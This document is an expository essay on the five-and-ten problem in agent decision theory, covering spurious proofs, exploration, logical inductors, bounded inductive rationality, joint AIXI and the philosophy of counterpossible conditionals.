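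The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. If the predictor is accurate, this policy earns $5 in the first case and $110 in the second, or $57.50 on average. But an agent that knows the bit and values both bills correctly takes the ten every time, and gets $10 either way. There is no bonus to gain when the bit is 0, and when it is 1, nothing the agent does now changes what it would have done if the bit were 0. An agent that hadn't yet learned the bit would want to commit itself to the better policy, and would rewrite its own decision rule if it could.

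The problem is artificial, but Garrabrant compares it to keeping a secret. If you refuse to answer questions only when you have something to hide, refusing reveals that you are hiding something, so it can be worth refusing even when you aren't. Poker players face the same problem.

A standard Bayesian agent can solve this problem by choosing a policy with the probabilities it had before it learned the bit, as updateless decision theory recommends. A logical inductor has no prior that it can go back to in this way, and Garrabrant didn't know how to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory. In this respect, giving up the standard theory of probability makes things worse. But Garrabrant's bits are independent of PA. If the bit were a digit of pi, a logically omniscient agent would have known it from the start, so it wouldn't have an uncertain prior to go back to either.

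### Is omniscience to blame?

Demski and Garrabrant claim that "logical omniscience forces the issue, but rejecting logical omniscience doesn't eliminate the issue". The first half is right about an agent that also knows its program and its input, since its beliefs then settle which bill it takes. The second half is not right if the issue is division by zero, which an agent can avoid by being slightly unsure of its action. It is right if the issue is that the agent can undervalue the ten and never find out. This can happen in quite different ways: the agent that searches for proofs has a valid proof that the ten leads to $0, while Garrabrant's agent has no such proof, only a price that nobody can make money by correcting.

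They make a similar point about uncertainty over the situation itself. Suppose an agent is only 95 per cent sure that it is facing the two bills. Within that 95 per cent, it can still make the usual mistake of valuing the five at $5 and the ten at $0, which puts the five ahead by 0.95 × $5 = $4.75. To offset this, the ten would have to be worth $95 more than the five in the remaining 5 per cent of cases.

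An agent with limited knowledge of logic doesn't have to take the five. If it starts with sound beliefs about what would happen if it took each bill, its uncertainty about its action lets it compare them in the ordinary way. But limited knowledge doesn't give it sound beliefs, and more time to think doesn't necessarily correct bad ones. In Garrabrant's example, the agent's logic improves every day, but its belief about taking the ten stays the same.

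The reader who asked about the rich trader suggested adding new traders before each decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, in the hope that the rich trader would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that it wouldn't, because the contracts are void if the agent takes the five, and the rich trader gets its money back no matter how likely the market made the ten seem. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

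## Does a small chance of every action remove the problem?

The ratio formula breaks down when taking the ten has probability zero, and the rich trader stays rich because the agent never takes the ten. An obvious remedy is to give every action some small chance. The agent could believe that it might slip and take the ten, or it could actually take the ten from time to time. The belief alone prevents division by zero, but the value of the ten then depends on what the agent thinks would make it slip.

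### Damaged circuits

Suppose an agent comes to a fork every morning. The left road leads to $5 and the right road to $10, and the agent's program sends it left. About one morning in a million, a cosmic ray damages its circuits and it goes right instead. It gets the $10, but it then has to pay $20 for repairs. The ratio formula gives

V(left) = $5

V(right) = $10 − $20 = −$10

Both values are accurate because the agent goes right only when it is damaged, so it goes left. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which the agent takes the best action only if it has been hit, and would then pay a large sum to have itself reset. Demski and Garrabrant use the version with two paths. They allow that an agent may have other good reasons for going left, but if it always goes left because of this reasoning, they think it has gone wrong.

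It makes no difference how rare the cosmic rays are. If they struck one morning in ten, V(right) would still be −$10. What matters is whether anything else could send the agent right. Let d be the chance of damage and s the chance of a harmless slip that also sends it right. Then

V(right) = $10 − $20 × d/(d + s).

This is more than $5 only if harmless slips are over three times as common as damage. A designer can therefore make the agent very uncertain about its hardware and still leave it with a very low estimate of the right road's value.

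The low value the agent assigns to the right road also comes from not taking it. If the agent went right on ordinary mornings, it would be undamaged on nearly all its trips down that road, and the same formula would give a value of almost exactly $10.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined conditional probabilities are only part of the problem. Even when these probabilities are defined, they depend on what might cause the agent to act, which may be unrelated to what the action would achieve. Modeling the choice as an intervention would remove the link between the damage and the choice and give the right road a value of about $10, but only if the agent already had a suitable causal diagram.

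Doubt about the hardware doesn't get rid of spurious proofs either, because those proofs are about what the program returns. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces the two bills can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

### Taking the ten now and then

The other proposal is called exploration. Garrabrant adds it to his agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent takes the five with a small probability ε and the ten with the same probability, regardless of what it expects. Otherwise it takes whichever bill has the higher expected value.

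This eventually ruins the rich trader with the 2-cent contracts. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent takes the ten on at least about one day in a hundred, and each time the trader loses 98 cents per contract. Traders who expect the ten to be worth 1 now make money, and they bid the price up until the agent prefers the ten.

Garrabrant shows that the agent ends up taking the ten on all but about a fraction ε of days. (Strictly, he bounds the lower density of fives, the lowest level that their running share keeps returning to.) The agent has learned what the ten is worth by taking it, so it takes the five only to explore.

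A logically omniscient agent needs a different source of exploration. Garrabrant's agent uses pseudorandom numbers, which the market can't predict in the time it has. An omniscient agent could predict them, so on a day when the numbers didn't trigger exploration, it would give one of the bills probability zero as before.

With a real coin, though, even a logically omniscient agent doesn't know whether it will explore. There is then a consistent possibility in which its program takes the ten and gets $10, so the ratio formula gives the right value even before the agent has learned anything from experience. This works like the trembling hand, except that the agent really does have a small chance of taking each action.

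### Why the agent mustn't see it coming

Suppose Garrabrant's agent could tell each morning whether it was going to explore. A rich trader could sell its 2-cent contracts only on days without exploration. The agent would never take the ten on those days, so the contracts would always be void and the price would stay at 2 cents. The agent would learn that the ten is worth 1 on exploration days, but keep taking the five on all other days.

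Demski and Garrabrant give this as a reason for keeping exploration unpredictable. Exploring may be the agent's only source of data about an action, so the agent must not be able to treat that data as a separate case and ignore it.

They suggest a simple way to do this, which is for the agent to take a different action whenever it is too sure of the one it will take. For example, it might take the ten whenever the market puts the chance of that below 1 per cent. If the price stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take the ten every day, and anyone who bought shares in "the agent takes the ten" would profit heavily, so the price can't stay there. If traders could tell in advance on which days the agent would take the ten, they would buy on those days, push the price above 1 cent and stop the agent from taking it. The price therefore stays close to the threshold, and the agent takes the ten on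 days that no efficient trader can predict.

Garrabrant regards exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule, and this version shows the resemblance clearly. The difference is that the agent takes an action when it considers the action very unlikely, rather than when it has proved that it won't take it.

### Accidents add up

Exploration does little harm when the worst possible result is losing $5. Garrabrant points out that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. Suppose a robot can always drive off a bridge, and explores that option with probability one in a million at each decision. After a million decisions, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has driven off the bridge.

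The designer could make exploration rarer over time, but this doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the robot's chance of exploring on day n is 1/n², independently of other days. These chances have a finite sum, so the robot explores only a finite number of times, which may leave some of its mistaken beliefs uncorrected. If the chance is 1/n instead, the sum is infinite and the robot never stops exploring, though it does so less and less often. If driving off the bridge is one of the actions it explores, it will eventually drive off the bridge.

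A sensible designer would exclude the bridge from exploration. But this requires knowing what would happen if the robot drove off it, which is the kind of thing the designer wanted to learn through exploration.

### The thieving guard

Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that an action's results might depend on why the agent took it. An exploring agent can take an action because it expects the action to be best or because its exploration rule requires it. One trivial difference is that the program may take longer to run in one case. A more important difference is that other agents may be able to predict deliberate actions but not random ones.

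Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's code. The interviewer may not be able to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, especially in a world where everybody explores.

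Suppose the job pays $100 a shift and there is always something worth $1,000 to steal. The agent is honest except when it explores, so the interviewer hires it. It earns $100 on most shifts and $1,100 on the few when it steals. It concludes that stealing is worth $1,000 more than honesty, and starts stealing by default. The next interviewer sees this in the agent's code and doesn't hire it, so the agent earns nothing.

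The agent had accurate records of what happens when a guard whom everyone has reason to trust steals unexpectedly, but it used them to predict what would happen if it stole all the time. Rare departures from the agent's habits made a bad policy look good here, whereas in the cosmic-ray case they made a good action look bad.

### Paid to be predictable

In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent gets a reward for taking the ten, but a much bigger one for being predicted to take the five. The prediction comes from the same logical inductor that the agent uses, so the predictor has no information that the agent lacks.

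For illustration, suppose the agent gets its bill plus $100 times the probability that the market gives to its taking the five. If the agent explores each bill 1 per cent of the time, it can expect:

| | When it usually takes the five | When it usually takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five today | $5 + $99 = $104 | $5 + $1 = $6 |
| Takes the ten today | $10 + $99 = $109 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

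The agent would earn much more in the left column. But it can look up today's prediction before it acts, and the prediction is the same whether or not it explores. So whatever it usually does, its records show that the ten pays $5 more than the five. It learns to take the ten and earns about $11 a day, while an agent that reliably took the five would earn about $104.

Garrabrant says that this is essentially Newcomb's problem. Many causal decision theorists would therefore say the agent is right to take the extra $5, because the market has already made its prediction. But this doesn't show that exploration lets the agent find out what each policy would bring. The agent never sees what happens when everyone expects it to take the five unless they expect that from the start, and in that case exploration leads it to stop taking the five.

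The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating and get 2 each. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, leaving both with 1. The agent notices that its opponent has become less cooperative, but sees no connection with its own choices, because its random actions on any given day don't affect what the opponent does that day.

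A sufficiently powerful predictor would avoid the difficulty. If it could foresee exploration, it would reward the agent for taking the five at random and punish it for taking the ten at random. In the example above, the five would pay $105 and the ten $10, and the agent would learn to take the five. Exploration gives reliable estimates of what actions are worth when a random action has the same consequences as a deliberate one, as when the agent simply gets the bill it takes.

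### Promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking what reward the agent would have received for an action it didn't take. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and only the action it takes has a reward, a number from 0 to 1. With each choice, the agent also estimates the reward it will get.

The agent also considers a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an action at every decision and promises a certain reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

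1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher, on average, than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, and consider an agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1. This promise is higher than the agent's estimate every day, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Each test yields the promised 1, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. To satisfy the second condition, the agent must raise its estimate to 1 on all but finitely many days. By the first condition, its average reward must then approach 1, which requires taking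 the ten on nearly every day.

A program can satisfy both conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance from time to time, so a hypothesis that runs out of money eventually gets another chance.

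For example, suppose the hypothesis in favour of the ten has 0.51, and its main rival recommends the five and bids 0.5. The first hypothesis bids all it has, wins, and receives 1. From then on it can bid 1 every day and get its money back.

Wealth helped a pessimist in Garrabrant's market, but it doesn't here, because a hypothesis that promises only 0.02 for taking the ten loses the auction. A hypothesis that promises more can win, and the agent then takes the ten and observes the actual reward.

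The theory also covers the case where the ten pays 1 only if a long calculation comes out a certain way, as 99 per cent of such calculations do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will be at least 0.99 in the long run if no efficient method can predict the exceptions among the days when the agent takes the ten. The agent doesn't need to prove in advance what the ten will pay.

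Their main example of self-reference is an offer with a safe option that pays 0.5 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe one, and 0 otherwise. No logically omniscient agent could always take the better option, because whichever option it was certain to take, the other would be better. A rational agent in their sense learns to take the safe option nearly every time, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, and what it would have paid when the agent takes the safe one isn't part of the theory's test.

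Researchers who study repeated choices more often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less it earned than another strategy would have. Agents that choose partly at random can keep their regret low even against an adversary. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring low regret, and use a variant of Newcomb's problem to show why. If p is the probability that the agent takes the first option, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. One that always takes the second gets only 1/4, but has no regret, because never taking the first option reduces that option's payoff to 1/4 too.

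The theory doesn't require the agent to test hypotheses at random, so a powerful enough predictor can work out when the agent will test them. With such a predictor, the agent learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The theory guarantees less when the predictor is as weak as the one in Garrabrant's example. Taking the ten there always brings at least $10, so the agent will average at least that, but it isn't guaranteed to reach $104. Similarly, two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also end up close to mutual defection.

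A version of the bridge problem also arises in this theory. Some hypothesis on the list will always predict a reward of 1 for driving off the bridge. Unless the agent's own estimate is already 1, it has to keep testing that hypothesis by driving off the bridge, and the theory assumes that the agent survives to make the next decision.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run, which can be very long. For example, the paper suggests an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. If the hypothesis in favour of the ten is tenth on the list and starts with nothing, it will take about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save up 0.5. A designer could choose a more generous allowance, but some hypotheses will always be far down the list.

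### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers have recently returned to Bayesian agents and given them beliefs about their own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, a variant of Hutter's ideal learner, AIXI. Unlike the original, joint AIXI predicts its own actions as well as its observations, treating both as parts of a single history.

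Joint AIXI uses the ratio formula to value an action. It never divides by zero, because its hypotheses include every computable process that could generate the history, and together they give every finite history a positive probability. This does not guarantee that the resulting values are good.

Wyeth and Hutter test this with an environment hardly more complicated than the two bills, in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0 and action 1 always gives a reward of 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, however long the history.

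This is a worst case. No program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices ever would. Joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if it rescales them to add up to exactly 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. But this result covers only predictions about the actions it actually takes. If the agent takes only the five from some day on, it will learn to predict what the five pays, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its predictions for the ten.

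*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory. Its agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each describing how the agent behaves as well as how everything else responds. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it was likely to take that action. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent therefore expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, unlike Garrabrant's exploring agent.

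The theory relies on two assumptions. The agent has a "grain of uncertainty" if it gives every possible history a positive probability, which ensures that the value of every action is defined. Meulemans and colleagues note that this is easy to arrange, for example by including one universe in which everything happens at random. The agent has a "grain of truth" if it gives some weight to the universe it inhabits. Its predictions, including those about its own behaviour, then converge to the correct ones.

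These assumptions are compatible with taking the five forever. Suppose the agent considers only two universes:

- In the first, which has a weight of 99 per cent, the agent always takes the five and gets $5.
- In the second, which has a weight of 1 per cent, the agent chooses a bill by tossing a coin. Whichever it chooses, it gets $0 with probability 0.8, $5 with probability 0.1 and $10 with probability 0.1.

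The agent never takes the ten in the first universe, so its estimate of the ten's value comes entirely from the second, where the average payment is $1.50. It values the five at about $4.98. Taking the ten would also convince the agent that it lived in the second universe and could expect only $1.50 a day from then on. It therefore takes the five, gets $5, and becomes more confident that it lives in the first universe.

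The first universe correctly describes what happens, so the agent has a grain of truth, and the second gives it a grain of uncertainty. Its predictions converge to the truth, but it loses $5 a day because the bills would have paid their face value. Like the cosmic ray, the second universe makes the agent think that it would take the ten only if something had gone badly wrong.

The example doesn't contradict the theory. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to behaviour that is nearly optimal by the agents' own beliefs, and they need further conditions to show that it is optimal by a standard the agents share. They also construct agents that consider every computable universe and give more weight to simpler ones. Such an agent might well value the ten correctly, since it is simpler for both bills to pay their face value than for only one to, but it would do so because it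 started with sensible beliefs about the ten, not because it had a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can work out what would happen if an agent behaved differently without assuming something about what else would change.

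## Can we say what would follow if a logical falsehood were true?

Any claim about what an agent would get by behaving differently must assume something about what else would change. If the agent is a program that returns 5, even the change in behavior is impossible, because its output follows from arithmetic. "If this program returned 10, it would get $10" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can ever be false. If they can't, they are all true, and the agent learns nothing from them.

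### Hobbes and the circle

In the 1650s Thomas Hobbes claimed to have squared the circle, that is, to have constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have since proved that nobody can. The philosopher Daniel Nolan uses this to compare two sentences:

- If Hobbes had managed it in secret, sick children living in South America would have cared.
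- If Hobbes had managed it in secret, those children would not have cared.

The first seems false and the second true, since the children would never have heard about it. But on the standard account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both are true. A conditional of this kind is true if its second half holds in all the closest possible worlds where its first half holds. No possible world contains a squared circle, so no world can make either sentence false. Both are therefore trivially true, as is any other conditional of this kind that starts by supposing a squared circle.

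There is no possible world where our program returns 10, either. So on the standard account, it is true that if the program returned 10, it would get $10, and also true that it would get $0, and that it would get a million dollars. The material conditional, "not B, or C", gave the same useless result, so the standard account is no improvement on it, at least for an action that contradicts the agent's own code.

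The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the standard account. One of his arguments goes like this:

1. The truth of "if A were so, C would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever C is. So counterpossibles are either all true or all false.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is true even when A is impossible.
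4. So all counterpossibles are true.

It is hard to object to step 3, so an opponent has to reject step 1.

Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Suppose there were a largest prime, p, and let N be one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. N would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, and there would be no larger primes to divide it by. But N would also not be prime, because it is bigger than p. So there is no largest prime. The proof uses two conditionals with the same impossible first half and incompatible second halves, and mathematicians accept both.

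Williamson thinks the first sentence about Hobbes seems false because people rely on a rule of thumb, which is to reject "if A, then not C" when they accept "if A, then C". The rule works whenever A is possible, which is nearly always the case in everyday life. He compares the mistake with our reaction to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". This sounds false but is true, because only a dolphin in Oxford without arms and legs could make it false, and there are no dolphins in Oxford. Mistakes like this can mislead philosophers because they feel just as intuitive as correct judgements. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) describes the worry that a theory that explains all our intuitions may be overfitted to bad data.

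### Worlds where logic fails

Williamson's opponents add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) give a simple version in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. In a possible world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. In an impossible world, the theorist stipulates which sentences are true, and those sentences need not be logically connected. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in every world that is like ours except that A is true. If A is possible, only possible worlds count, so ordinary conditionals behave much as before. If A is impossible, the relevant worlds are impossible too, and C can be false in some of them. For example, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" can be false.

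Berto and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine proofs by contradiction. What we keep fixed when we suppose something depends on the context. In a mathematical proof we keep the rest of arithmetic fixed, so both conditionals about the largest prime are true. In a discussion of what the physical world would be like if there were a largest prime, we might keep different things fixed.

They also have a good objection to Williamson's rule of thumb. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false, so we can't be rejecting one because we accept the other. This weakens his explanation of our intuitions but doesn't affect his four-step argument.

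In another of Nolan's examples, someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you say 11. Surely you would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps, 0 would be 1. Since you gave 0 right answers, you would have given 1. The same reasoning applies to the two bills. The program returns 5, so if it returned 10, then 5 would equal 10. Subtracting 5 from each side would give 0 = 5, and the agent's $10 would be worth $0.

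Berto and colleagues would say that this keeps too much fixed. We can suppose that the program's output is different without also insisting that it is still 5. That seems right, and it is presumably what people do when they think about the ten. But the theory of impossible worlds doesn't require it. In one impossible world the program returns 10 and gets $10, in another it returns 10 and gets $0, and we can count either as the world most like ours. So the theory, like a Popper function, is compatible with the agent having the right opinion about the ten but doesn't guarantee it.

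Another problem is that statements true in an impossible world need not have their usual logical consequences there. Suppose the program returns 10 in some impossible world, and "if the program returns 10, it gets $10" is also true there. It doesn't follow that the program gets $10 in that world. The theorist can add that it does, but an agent working out the consequences of an action needs to know which inferences it may still use.

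People seem to reason well enough about what would follow if a logical falsehood were true. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, an open problem that roughly asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. Saying so would still seem sensible even if someone proved that P and NP are different. Dickson, in *Against Vacuism*, argues that scientists also reason with counterpossibles (conditionals whose "if" part is impossible) in ways that don't treat them all as true.

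### Changing what an algorithm returns

An agent might try to avoid reasoning from a logical falsehood by thinking about its hardware. A fault could make the machine display 10 when its program returns 5, so "if this machine displayed 10" describes something possible. But if a copy of the agent is in the next room, a fault in one machine doesn't affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should instead suppose that its algorithm returns something different, so that every copy's output changes too. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent would then compare a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate with 1 each if both defect, and cooperate.

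Their first attempt to formalize this extends Pearl's causal diagrams. One node stands for the algorithm's output, with arrows to the agent's action and the copy's action. To evaluate an option, we change the algorithm's node and follow the arrows. In the example of the two bills, setting the node to 10 makes the agent take the ten and get $10. No step requires a proof that the node is really 5.

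The difficulty is how to draw the diagram. A detailed description of the world contains physical parts, not algorithms, and a copy may be in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Even a reliable method of finding exact copies wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the diagram includes this connection, the options are worth

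V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

V(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4,

so the agent cooperates. If the diagram shows only exact copies, it treats the opponent's choice as independent, and the agent defects.

It is also unclear how a change to one algorithm should affect others. Suppose our agent takes the ten if some distant digit of π is even and the five if it is odd, and another program pays the agent a bonus if the same digit is even. The digit is in fact odd. Would the agent get the bonus if it took the ten? We could draw the digit as a common cause of both programs. Changing the agent's output then leaves the digit odd, and there is no bonus. But the two programs do the same calculation and differ only in what they call the results, so we could also draw the second as a copy of the first. Then both outputs change, and the agent gets the bonus. Both diagrams correctly describe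 what actually happens.

An experimenter can sometimes learn what a cause affects by changing it and seeing what else changes, but nobody can change a digit of π to see what would follow.

### Searching for proofs about any program

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt uses proofs in PA instead of a diagram. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so we can search for proofs of what the environment returns if the agent returns a given action. Any such proof has to account for the agent's copies, however well disguised. The procedure starts with the best outcome and works down until it finds a proof that some action leads to the outcome being considered, then picks that action. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

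This order of search protects an agent that is choosing for itself. But Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of the best action available to any program, and the search procedure fails as a definition even in a simple case. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, and its code is just "return Low". PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returned Med, it would get 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action.

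One could reply that this program doesn't choose anything, so it has no best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complicated a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" on it is one. But a program that searches for proofs is just as deterministic as one that always returns Low, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain which deterministic programs have options.

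An agent that uses the procedure to make its own choices can also do badly. In a game taken from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and such an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. Its skill at prediction cost it money, because the human could rely on it to foresee the 9 and write 1.

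A proof-based agent also can't deal with chance, since there may be no proof of what an action leads to. The obvious change is to use expected utility given that A() = 10, but if the program returns 5, that condition has probability zero and the agent has to divide by zero again. Soares and Fallenstein say they aren't sure it even makes sense to ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something else, or how that failure would affect other statements.

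### The length of a proof

PA proves both that taking the ten leads to $10 and that it leads to $0. Perhaps one proof is better than the other. Suppose the agent's program doesn't search for proofs and runs for a trillion steps before it returns 5. We can prove that taking the ten leads to $10 by reading the line of the universe's program that specifies this payoff. To prove that it leads to $0, we first have to prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which may require a record of all trillion steps.

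Researchers at a MIRI workshop turned this into a conjecture, which Scott Garrabrant published. Suppose A is false, and the shortest proof of "if A, then C" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not C". Then, according to the conjecture, C would really follow from A. Garrabrant left it informal because nobody had a definition of what would "really follow". A precise definition would itself have solved much of the problem.

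*An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior* gives some support for the idea. It describes a process that accepts A, then draws other sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely, and keeps those consistent with what it has already accepted. If there is a simple proof of "if A, then C", the process will probably accept everything the proof needs before it considers C, and it then has to accept C as well. A long proof needs more sentences, so the process is more likely to have rejected one of them.

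Williamson explains the same pattern less charitably. He says that when an impossible supposition leads to both C and "not C", people accept whichever they reach first and then reject the other. They may think C is true in the closer impossible world when it was just quicker to derive. If he is right, the conjecture measures how easy something is to think of. This is a serious worry for the agent, which, as we saw, took the five because it found the wrong proof first.

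Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to the conjecture, which we have already met as the bridge problem without a troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so leads to 10. PA can prove that action 1 leads to 0:

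1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA must be consistent.
2. From the agent's code, PA proves that action 1 leads to 10.
3. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10. Since the universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

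If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. There is no proof of the opposite, however long. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the sentence the agent is looking for, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency.

According to the conjecture, the agent would get 0 from action 1, and PA would be inconsistent. But PA is consistent, and it is hard to see why a different choice by the agent would change that, so we would expect the agent to get 10. Someone less confident might think either result is possible, but the conjecture implies that the agent would certainly get 0, which is the stranger result.

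It doesn't help to require that both proofs exist. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to some large length limit. PA can then prove the right answer, that action 1 leads to 10, but for a bad reason. The proof simulates the whole search, shows that the agent takes action 2, and then uses the fact that anything follows from the false supposition that it takes action 1. This proof has to be longer than the agent's limit, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof of the wrong answer, that action 1 leads to 0, is still short.

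The conjecture also goes wrong in Slepnev's world with a long calculation, where the spurious proof can be much shorter than the honest one.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a second version, which uses proof lengths to define a distance between a set of axioms and a statement. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length to build a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible situations. The values it assigns don't always add up as probabilities do, even for two statements that can't both be true. The paper shows that such answers can have a precise definition, but one based on proof length could still give the wrong answer in Eisenstat's universe.

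### Ignoring where the action came from

In both examples, the misleading proof reasons backwards from the action to what must have made the agent take it. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests evaluating the action without that information. It argues that we can't decide a choice is good just because we would have made it only in circumstances where it was right. To find out what taking the ten is worth, the agent replaces its own action in the universe's program with 10 and sees what the program returns. The program returns $10, and the agent never has to reconcile this with the fact that the agent itself returns 5.

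This handles the two bills, Eisenstat's universe and the program that always returns Low. But one reader replied that it is "basically CDT", or causal decision theory, which intervenes on an action. It may therefore fail on the problems that led theorists to search for proofs, such as those where a predictor simulates the agent. If the agent replaces only its own action, the simulation's action doesn't change. To replace the action in every copy, the agent has to recognise them all, which was the difficulty with diagrams. The proposal's author answered that the aim was only to get extremely simple decisions right, and the five-and-ten problem may be the easiest decision there is.

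That is a fair answer, and the objection won't trouble anyone who already accepts causal decision theory. If the copy's choice should stay fixed when the agent considers an alternative, replacing only the agent's action is the correct method rather than a shortcut. The agent still needs to know which part of the world is its own action, but this requires much less than a general theory of what follows from a logical falsehood.

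### Treating yourself as somebody else

A 2026 proposal is that an agent should model itself as if it were someone else, using the same abilities it uses to predict other agents. It is based on how people think about things they are sure they won't do. A cook is practically certain not to put a hand on a hot stove, but knows what would happen and takes care not to do it for that reason. People seem to do something like this modelling with their future selves. When you set an alarm, you guess how sleepy you will be tomorrow, much as you might guess how sleepy a friend will be.

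This is a plausible account of what people do, and it may explain why the two bills don't confuse them. You can imagine someone else taking either bill, even if you know which one they prefer. But a logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from simulating an exact copy of itself, because it already knows that the copy returns 5. It has to simulate something simpler, such as a person-shaped object that could pick up either bill, and decide what to leave out. If the world reacts to the agent's code, leaving out the code could remove what matters. By its own account, the proposal postpones the problem, since it doesn't yet explain how an agent comes to treat something as external.

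### Are there any right answers?

Perhaps the search for the correct conditional is a mistake. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* takes causes to be real but is more doubtful about counterfactuals. On this view, which follows Pearl, to say what would have happened is to change part of a model of the world by hand and report what the altered model does. We do this because it is a convenient way to get information about causes, and no further fact makes one alteration the right one.

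This view explains a lot of the disagreement. There are two diagrams for the digit of π because there are two ways to alter the model. Someone interested in what the agent's hardware causes can leave the copy alone, and someone choosing an algorithm for both machines can change them together, without the two disagreeing about anything that happens.

But an agent still has to use one of these models, and it is hard to say how it should choose without circular reasoning. The natural defense of a method for constructing conditionals is that an agent using it would do well. That claim is itself a conditional, so evaluating it requires a method for constructing conditionals. One writer who thinks counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction accepts this circularity, arguing that we can only examine our way of thinking about alternatives from inside it.

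Demski and Garrabrant take the sceptical view seriously and suggest that correct conditionals may look easy to find only because we set up decision problems from the outside. When we describe the two bills and then ask which program does best, we have already divided the world into an agent and a gap where other agents could go, and the agent in the problem can't see that division.

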